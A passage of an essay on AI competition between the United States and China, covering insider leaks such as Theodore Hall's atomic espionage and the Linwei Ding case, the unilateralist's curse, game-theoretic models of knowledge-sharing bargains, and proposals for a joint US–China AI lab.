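The case that Washington knowingly tolerates the risk of theft is stronger. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, complains that Washington's light-touch policy leaves commercial companies to defend themselves against state spies. He cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI, written with unusual inside access, that found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development. After such warnings, Washington can hardly claim not to know the risk. But its stated reason for light regulation is innovation, which is a reason to accept the risk of theft without wanting the theft. The three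 agencies also say that the Chinese distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness", but that concerns the government on the receiving side. Many of the leading Chinese models are already open-weight, so Beijing has little need to share them secretly.

Secrecy limits how much this absence of evidence can show. Nixon's 1970 decision stayed hidden until 1989. Even a confirmed theft, or a suspected one such as Chinese access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, would not show whether anyone in Washington had welcomed it. Stronger evidence would be an order to leave a known security hole open, a warning that an agency withheld from a company, or an investigation that officials called off. In the Pakistani case, an arms control official made an allegation of this kind, saying that the State Department might have influenced the outcome of a nuclear smuggling trial to protect relations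 with Pakistan (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

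## Why have insiders leaked technology to break a monopoly?

Employees sometimes want a rival state to have a technology when their own government does not. Theodore Hall was a young physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. He gave the Soviet Union secrets of the plutonium bomb and later explained that he had feared an American monopoly. The American government did not authorize the transfer, so it was theft rather than sharing. His reason was similar to the one that people now give for wanting a balance of AI power.

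### What Hall and Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Hall was 18 when he went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. By the summer of 1944 he could see that Germany was losing the war and would never build a bomb, and he began to worry about America being the only country with one. That October he contacted Soviet intelligence. He later gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and of several ways to purify plutonium.

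According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, Hall wrote in 1997 that he had worried about what a nuclear monopoly might lead to if a depression followed the war. He admitted no specific act of espionage in that statement. In a television interview the next year, he said more directly that he had feared a monopoly could turn one nation into a menace like Nazi Germany. He gave these explanations half a century later, when he had a reputation to defend. He also had left-wing sympathies in his youth, so fear of a monopoly may not have been his only motive.

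Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, also spied at Los Alamos. Neither man knew that the other was spying. Fuchs was a committed communist and began passing secrets to Moscow in 1941, when there was no American bomb and so no monopoly to break. He gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb and early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. Nancy Greenspan argues in her 2020 biography that he acted for the good of mankind, but several reviewers rejected that conclusion.

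The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely resembled the American one, even in its outward shape. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one to two years. Hall's contribution is hard to isolate because Fuchs described the same weapon, and the head of the Soviet program probably used each man's reports to check the other's. The Los Angeles Times describes a book on Hall by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who say he was the first to reveal the implosion principle. In 1945, most American atomic scientists guessed that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and it took four with the spies' help. Even with stolen documents, the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors.

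### The case for breaking a monopoly

A state that alone holds a decisive weapon can threaten every other state without fearing retaliation, so Hall's argument does not depend on a good opinion of Stalin. The state's present leaders may be decent, but they cannot bind whoever governs after the next election or economic collapse. Voters cannot correct the problem if they do not know the weapon exists, and in 1944 Americans did not. The officials who do know are the ones who benefit from the monopoly. Some scientists, including Niels Bohr, tried instead to persuade Allied leaders to inform the Soviet Union themselves, but failed. If the rival will build the weapon within a few years anyway, a leak mostly shortens the period in which one side could use it without risk.

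The journalist David Lindorff goes further in his book on Hall. According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), he argues that by ending the American monopoly, Hall and Fuchs brought about mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits Lindorff's account. But the United States also dropped no atomic bombs during its four postwar years of monopoly, even when the Soviets blockaded Berlin in 1948. Hall's argument depends on what the United States would have done with the extra year or two of monopoly it would have had without the spies. The monopoly might have lasted into the Korean War, which began in June 1950, and Washington might have been more willing to use the bomb there. But some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin bolder when he approved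 the North Korean invasion. The leak may therefore have made that war more likely and a nuclear attack during it less likely. The leak also didn't calm the arms race. Five months after the Soviet test, President Truman announced that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb.

Applied to AI, the argument has a tension that was mostly hidden in Hall's version. The leaker has to excuse the leak by saying that the rival would have caught up soon anyway, but also show that it matters by saying that the monopoly would have lasted. If the leading state could use its AI to stay ahead forever, as some writers on superintelligence fear, a leak might prevent permanent domination, but it would also change the world far more than Hall did, and a mistake would do more harm. If the lead is only a few months, a leak does less harm, but there is also less reason for it.

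### What a leaker cannot control

In the 1997 statement, Hall recalled planning a single brief meeting "just to inform them of the existence of the A-bomb project", but he ended up telling them how the bomb worked.

He also could not take any of it back or decide who would use it next. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear program, which nobody at Los Alamos could have prevented. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and prepared to publish it. They thought that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite make policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help India, Pakistan and South Africa build such bombs, and judged publication worth the risk. People in neighboring countries, who would have borne that risk, had no part in the decision.

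Hall's decision has the same problem. At 19 he chose for Americans, for Soviet citizens living under Stalin, and for everyone else in range of the bombs. He knew a great deal about implosion but no more than other people about whether the United States would turn fascist, which it did not. An AI researcher is in a similar position, and can know how capable a model is without knowing how either government would behave with it.

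For more than five years, the United States also did not know what Hall had given the Soviet Union, so the leak did little for the kind of stability that depends on each side knowing what the other has. American codebreakers identified him only in 1950, from an intercepted Soviet message. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read such messages. The public learned of the evidence in 1995.

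### Twenty well-meaning insiders

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a more general problem. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everybody, and all of them want what is best for everybody but rely on their own judgment. If the step is harmful, it happens as soon as one person wrongly thinks it is good. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, even if the group's average judgment is sound.

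In a hypothetical case, 20 insiders could each leak a model, and the leak would do more harm than good. Each insider has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly believing the opposite. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one leaks the model is about 64 percent. With N insiders and an error rate of p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Insiders able to leak | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time |
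|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If the 20 insiders voted instead, the chance that a majority would wrongly favor the leak would be less than one in a billion.

Both calculations assume that the insiders make their mistakes independently, but people in one laboratory read the same memos and share the same fears. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance of a leak would fall back to 5 percent. A vote would go wrong just as often, so voting would have no advantage. Real laboratories fall somewhere between fully independent and identical mistakes.

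Bostrom and colleagues derive the error rate from how bad the step is. They model each person's estimate of its value as the true value plus a random error. When the step is worse than neutral by one standard deviation of that error, each person mistakes it for beneficial about 16 percent of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one takes it is about half. A 5 percent error rate corresponds to a worse step, about 1.6 standard deviations below neutral. So the danger is greatest for moderately bad leaks, because informed people can honestly disagree about them.

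An insider who understands this can correct for it. If colleagues know the same facts and none of them has leaked, their restraint is evidence that the leak is a bad idea. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people could each act, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, likewise argues that whether the curse applies depends on how agents reason. But a would-be leaker has trouble making the correction. Hall could not safely ask his colleagues for their views, and he did not know that Fuchs had already acted.

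The paper therefore suggests rules that do not depend on good estimates, such as obeying existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." The obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him.

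In Hall's case, the result of the imagined vote depends heavily on who votes. His colleagues and the American public would almost certainly have refused to give Stalin the bomb. Humanity as a whole, including the countries that an American monopoly would have left exposed, might have been more evenly divided. The paper leaves open whether everybody affected should have a vote, so an insider can get the answer they want by choosing which voters to imagine.

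The three philosophers concede that defying authority may have done more good than harm in history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* centers its reply on this concession. The philosophers answer that people may remember the successes better, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a push toward defiance helped. This leaves open whether defiance generally does more good than harm, but the historical record gives little support for leaking a weapon or a powerful model. Many celebrated dissenters published ideas, which other people could test and reject. A government that receives a working design has no reason to reject it, even if the leaker was wrong about politics.

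### Linwei Ding's supercomputer company

The best-documented insider case in AI involves a different motive. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between 2022 and 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's custom chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. They contained know-how for building AI infrastructure rather than model weights. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

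Most of the evidence suggests that Ding's motive was commercial. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

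One line in the record does sound like an argument for balance. Ding wrote in a late 2023 application to a government talent program in Shanghai that he planned to help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level." But he wrote this to win official support, after the thefts for which the jury convicted him, so it is weak evidence that he stole to correct an imbalance between states.

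In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). The judge imposed one day less than a year, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

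Bostrom's model does not describe Ding, because it assumes that everybody acts for the common good. Commercial thieves add to the risk that the table shows, and appeals to conscience will not stop them. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder is not a clear example of Hall's motive either, because he is not charged with acting for a foreign power. Some public arguments for parity between the two countries are closer to Hall's thinking. In 2025, for instance, Goldstein and Salib argued for a joint laboratory, but they addressed governments and gave away no secrets.

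### Leaking and whistleblowing

Lawful whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a channel that the law protects, usually to an authority that can investigate. For example, California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of large developers who report a danger of catastrophe to state or federal authorities. Such a report describes what the company is doing, while a leak like Hall's gives the recipient the ability to do it too.

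This difference changes the consequences of a mistake. If 20 employees each have a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the regulator has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one. The regulator can investigate a false alarm and dismiss it, but a rival state that receives a model by mistake will keep it.

Ellsberg falls between the two. He went to the press instead of using a protected channel, but he revealed how the government was conducting a war and gave no foreign state a weapon. Hall originally planned to tell the Soviets only that the project existed. That would have been less harmful than what he did, but it would still have been a secret disclosure to a foreign power.

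The legal route poorly suits an insider who mainly fears a monopoly. A company breaks no law by being ahead, so there may be no wrongdoing to report, and any report would go to an authority of the leading state. The insider can still resign and argue in public. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He shared some of Hall's fear of American power and campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, but he could change policy only by persuading other people.

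## When would a leader and a laggard both keep a sharing bargain?

A government that shares technology by choice can ask for something in return, which the victim of a theft or leak cannot. A leader in AI would most want the laggard to stop racing. But no court could enforce such a deal between the United States and China, so it would last only while both governments preferred keeping it to breaking it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to find out when both would prefer to keep it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not build weapons.

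### A race with an option to share

In the model, two states each hold some units of AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and sometimes produces a new unit. It can also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, which hurts both states, whichever state caused it.

Each unit of knowledge has a fixed value per period. A state that alone holds a unit gets its full value, and if both states hold it, each gets half. The bigger prize is transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Every new discovery at the frontier has the same small chance of being the breakthrough, so neither state knows how far away it is. The state that gets there first receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss in every later period. Neither state can make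 another move after the breakthrough.

At the end of each period, the state that is ahead may give the other some of its knowledge. The recipient avoids the failures in the original research because the leader already knows which designs work.

Without an agreement, the states may race until one reaches transformative AI or falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit each time it makes a discovery. If either state breaks these terms, they go back to competing for good.

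The laggard then gains knowledge as fast, on average, as if it did its own research, but it pays for no research and causes no failures. In return, it gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. The leader loses the exclusive use of its older knowledge, but it is certain to win and suffers only from its own failures.

This bargain keeps the gap between leader and laggard at the same number of units, and the laggard agrees to lose. The model also ends at the breakthrough, when a real laggard could still resort to sabotage, which Stafford and Trager leave to future work. Their bargain therefore suits a laggard that would be hurt by losing but could bear it.

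### Why the leader would stop paying

Instead of sharing its knowledge, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but a single large payment would fail at once because the laggard could take the money and go on racing. Regular payments can fail more slowly, because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still. As the gap grows, the leader has less reason to fear a race and so less reason to keep paying.

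Suppose a laggard starts two discoveries behind and would give up the race, even without payment, if it fell five behind. At a gap of five, the leader stops paying because doing so won't set off a race. At four, the laggard sees that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it resumes research while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this, so at three it has no reason to pay for restraint that is about to end. The same reasoning applies at two, so the deal never starts.

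Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the gap from growing. The laggard could always resume the race as close behind as when it stopped, and this threat gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Giving the laggard access to a model that the leader can switch off is probably more like paying it money, since the laggard learns little that would help it race again.

Payments work in some versions of the model, and in some cases only payments work. If discoveries are rare, even a leader that is one discovery away from stopping will keep paying for a long time, and the laggard may accept that. A deal based on money also becomes more robust to surprises as the gap grows, because the laggard has less to gain from returning to the race. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and payment fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way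 off.

The threat to resume research is weaker in practice than in the model, which assumes that a state keeps its full research ability after years of doing none. A real AI program would lose engineers and miss several generations of chips. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on using AI's benefits in diplomacy, suggests that China could halt a program without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke the agreement. This would preserve the threat, but it would also let China cheat quickly.

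### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

A deal is sometimes easiest when the laggard is far behind. If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth more but failures are costly, a distant laggard would keep researching without a deal, so the leader shares to avoid damage from the laggard's failures.

The main result of *The IAEA Solution* is about races in which coming first matters a great deal. If ordinary advances are also valuable enough that the laggard would do research however far behind it was, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance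 of being transformative AI. Under the bargain, the leader therefore takes 25 periods on average to reach it.

| Gap in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it has a good chance of overtaking | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it has little fear of being overtaken |

In this example, the loser of the race loses 4 per period and the winner gains 1. If the loss were 1 instead of 4, no deal would hold, whatever the gap between the two states. The laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader would have too little to lose from a race to give anything away. A guarantee that protected whichever side lost could therefore remove the leader's reason to share.

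The bargain also fails if ordinary advances are too valuable, because each side then does better to break it, whatever the gap between them. This is worrying for AI, because companies in both countries already earn money from ordinary AI models. Nobody has measured where the real race falls in the model's range, and there may be little room for a bargain, since the workable gap in the example is only one discovery wide.

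It is also unclear how to measure what the leader shares or how far ahead it is. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had found up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a follower that starts six months behind, distinguishes two measures of a lead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. The two differ if the follower moves faster or slower than the leader did, and a leader judging the threat from the follower would care mainly about the catch-up time.

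Other models help explain why a pause without any sharing is hard to keep. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state prefers a joint moratorium to secretly or openly racing alone if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike, W is the winner's advantage, 1 − s is the chance that a racer's winning AI causes a catastrophe, C is the damage from that catastrophe, and B measures how much racing alone improves a state's odds. With invented values (W = 0.8, s = 0.9 and a middle term of one half), the condition for keeping the moratorium becomes C ≥ 4L − 1. A leader with a 30 percent chance of losing keeps it if C is at least 0.2. A laggard with a 70 percent chance of losing needs C to be at least 1.8, which is nine times as high. Sharing technology with the laggard could offset this difference.

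The leader may be willing to join even when it is well ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of treaties enforced by devices built into chips, finds that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may still gain from a treaty. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Racing is then worth 1.2 to the leader if it is safe, but only 0.96, less than the agreement, if it carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader still hesitated, the laggard could offer concessions, although the leader is usually expected to be the one making them.

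### Cheating that the other side cannot see

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot openly use what it discovers without giving itself away, and any failure it causes reveals the secret research and ends the deal. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. But when transformative AI is many periods away, or when failures are likely or damaging, the laggard complies even though nobody checks, because a small chance of winning is not worth the cost of research.

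In the other extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, and the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. The deal can collapse through bad luck. If the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, the gap closes and the leader has nothing left to give, but the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating. The bargain still holds for some parameter values.

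These results are encouraging, but in the draft only one side at a time is uncertain about the other, whereas the United States and China would each have doubts. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that outsiders could probably see, and that a little cheating might help by making laggards more willing to sign. The leader might worry more about a small secret team if that team could make much progress with stolen weights.

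Beliefs about the rival's rationality matter too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms watch each other's progress and can stop but never restart. The model's results depend on how quickly each firm learns what the other is doing and on whether each thinks the other is rational. Neither firm can threaten to resume, which is the threat that sustains Stafford and Trager's bargain.

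### When knowing the gap makes the race worse

A sharing bargain tells each side roughly how far apart they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this knowledge can lower or raise the risk of disaster. In its model, two states race to deploy a military technology. Each has a fixed research capability and chooses how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The winner's technology may cause a disaster that harms both states. Sacrificing more performance for safety makes a disaster less likely but also reduces a state's chance of winning. A race is "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

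If both capabilities become public, two states that find they are far apart compete less, while two that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. In a race that is not very decisive, the first effect is stronger, so openness is safer than secrecy. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, secrecy can be safer.

In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, a smaller gap can make disaster much more likely. The leader's level of safety is then the gap divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins instead. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes every precaution and causes no disaster. If it is 0.45 ahead, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and if it is 0.09 ahead, the chance is 90 percent.

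Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, it had 40. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the buildup. Disclosure had the opposite effect with Sputnik, the first satellite. Its launch publicly proved how far the Soviets had come, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried to launch their own. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

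Habryka's hope that rivals would relax if they could look at each other's AI models therefore depends on timing. Openness probably helps while nobody knows what research will work, but it may start a sprint once two nearly level states can see what remains to be done. Stafford and Trager are more optimistic about openness because in their model the states deal with each other repeatedly, and each can punish a rival it catches cheating. They also doubt that anyone yet knows the exact steps to transformative AI. Both points favor making a bargain early.

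### The laggard that can still win

Whether closing the gap is safe also depends on what the laggard does while it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each must decide when to deploy it and whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better.

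In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that deploys the best version of its technology has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version with a 1 percent chance. A laggard that hates its rival and has technology good enough to win might gamble on its best version, so the danger falls if it catches up. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits to deploy until it catches up, and the danger rises when it does.

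This makes the Goldilocks gap look riskier. A leader agrees to share only with a laggard that could plausibly win, but a hostile laggard in that position also tends to gamble. If a bargain at that distance broke down, the race could become dangerous. The two models measure distance differently, so this risk is plausible but not established.

The same paper finds that making a technology safer can sometimes make disaster more likely. In an example with low enmity, the laggard does not deploy at all if a state's most powerful version has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster when deployed. Below that level, both states always use their most powerful versions. An improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Large improvements do not have this effect, nor do improvements to technology that both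 states would deploy anyway.

### Testing the analogy with nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main historical evidence for such a bargain. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and could expect help with civilian nuclear technology in return. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might grow enormously within a decade. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

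The negotiations fit the model fairly well. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft that mainly banned the spread of weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Some of the objectors were on a 1958 American list of countries that could build a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the text, and the final version called for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, with the superpowers making concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and most countries accepting because they were not too close.

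Emery-Xu, Trager and colleagues use the same treaty as an example of a large gap that everyone could see, which made racing futile. Both readings may be partly right, since the signatories ranged from industrial powers to countries with no nuclear industry.

Historians dispute how much the exchange mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping the countries that gave up weapons, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was essential to selling the treaty, whatever the United States intended. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers required recipients to join nonproliferation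 agreements. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still debate whether the system has done more harm than good.

The analogy with the United States and China is also weak because the treaty was a deal between nuclear powers and everybody else. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb had the protection of an ally that kept it. The treaty did not stop the race between the two leaders, the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept adding warheads for most of the Cold War. Even the arms reduction treaty of 1991 left each with about 6,000 deployed. China today is more like the Soviet Union of the late 1940s, which refused the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and built its own bomb.

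The treaty also relied on a workable distinction between civilian and military technology. Nuclear knowledge serves both purposes, but inspectors can measure enriched uranium. In Stafford and Trager's model, every unit of ordinary AI knowledge is a step toward transformative AI. A leader that shares older discoveries keeps its lead but moves the laggard closer to the breakthrough, which matters if the deal ends suddenly.

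### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Most published proposals for sharing AI would preserve the leader's advantage. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which barely changes the balance between giver and recipient, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. The line is blurry, since a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back also gives the recipient power.

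Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as that post describes it, is a proposal to share benefits. A coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, and its members would receive benefits to offset the burden of regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related proposal in a 2024 essay, in which democracies would first secure a lead in AI and then offer its benefits to more and more countries that supported their strategy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

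These offers could work well for countries that have no prospect of building frontier models, because they would get something they could not make and give up little. China would give up much more. The post suggests offering competitors narrow AI systems useful mainly for defense, for instance against biological weapons, in exchange for credible promises to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. The leader would need some way to detect a broken promise.

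According to the post, benefits alone are unlikely to persuade China to stop building very advanced AI, because China would fear that the United States might keep full control of the technology and then break its word. Power-sharing would give China something harder to take away, such as a say in how the United States uses its most advanced models, or a copy of one. That could reassure China, but the United States would be handing over much of what it had raced to obtain.

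Money held by a third party, inspections, formal treaties and small reversible steps could make either kind of promise more believable for a while. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that they may stop working if the leader gets close to a decisive lead, because it could then break almost any commitment with few consequences. The knowledge-sharing bargain has the same weakness. The leader does not share its last discovery, which turns out to be transformative AI, and the laggard's threat to race again is then worthless. A laggard that fears what the leader would do next therefore has to secure its share of power before the breakthrough, while it can still threaten to compete.

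## Could a joint US–China lab replace the race?

Stafford and Trager's bargain leaves only the leader with the newest discovery, which could be the breakthrough. A joint laboratory would avoid this by giving both countries each frontier discovery as soon as it was made. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for one in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published seven weeks after their essay on DeepSeek.

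### What Goldstein and Salib propose

Goldstein and Salib first reject disarmament. When the United States and Russia limited their nuclear launchers under the New START treaty, each could spend the savings on things its citizens valued more. But a frontier model is both a weapon and a civilian tool, and Goldstein and Salib expect its civilian uses in science, medicine and industry to matter more than its military ones. Both countries would lose much of what they hope to gain from AI if they gave up such models.

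This is a good argument against giving up frontier AI altogether, but milder limits are possible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, under which progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss such limits.

*Leaked or Shared* also rejects a simple promise to share models. A model is a file, so the leading country could copy it for the other almost for free. If it always did so, neither country would gain a decisive military advantage by being first. But either country could develop a better model in secret and send the other an inferior one.

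One proposal is to merge one of the best American AI companies with one of the best Chinese ones, for instance OpenAI with DeepSeek, into a lab that might be called OpenSeek. It would recruit the top researchers of both countries by offering the highest pay, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it until it had the world's largest stock of chips. The lab would make two versions of each base model, each trained further to suit one country's politics and values. The governments would also split inference compute roughly equally, so that each could run about the same number of copies.

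As long as the lab stays at the frontier, each government can be confident that it has the best model, because it has the lab's model. Goldstein and Salib add that the lab could manage the dangers of new systems more responsibly than two racing countries would. They even welcome gossip between American and Chinese researchers, which companies now treat as leaking, because it would help keep the two countries evenly matched.

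### A secret project beside the lab

A joint lab removes the need to trust a rival's promise to share, but each government still needs to know whether the other is building a better model elsewhere. Either could send the lab its second-best researchers and keep the best at home.

A secret project would be harder to hide than a secret model. The leading researchers know one another and would notice if some were missing from a joint lab that offered the highest pay. Hiding a project would get easier as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project could then use many copies of the joint model and a small human staff.

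The lab could also make cheating easier. Goldstein and Salib do not say whether each government would hold the weights of its version. A government that held them could continue the training in private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab used 100 units of computing power to train a model and that a rival starting from nothing would need 120 to beat it. A government that started from the lab's weights might need only 20 more. Keeping the weights inside the lab would block this shortcut, but each government would then depend on a service that the other could help shut down.

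The US and Chinese militaries would probably keep some work secret even with a joint lab. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that cyber weapons lose most of their value once a rival knows what they are. A government might therefore join the lab in good faith and still run a classified program, which would look much like cheating from the outside.

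### What happened to joint control in 1946

American officials faced a similar problem with the atomic bomb. In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer looked for a way to control it internationally. Their report rejected any system that "relies on inspection and similar police-like methods", including the obvious plan of letting every country do nuclear work and sending inspectors to check that nobody was building bombs. Inspectors would have had to judge what a reactor or a mine was for, and national rivalry would have turned each judgment into a dispute.

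The report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines. The authority would run the dangerous plants itself and leave only safer work to national governments. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The report also proposed spreading the plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no single country would hold them all.

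Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The veto would remain. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

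Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own program while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin also had a crash program under way and, thanks to Fuchs and Hall, the design of the plutonium bomb. Truman would have seen little reason to give up a monopoly he expected to last. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer argued that they soon would.

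In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this period that radical plans for joint control can win wide support when a technology seems to threaten everyone, but that this support may be weak or cynical. They also think secrecy was important and perhaps harmful.

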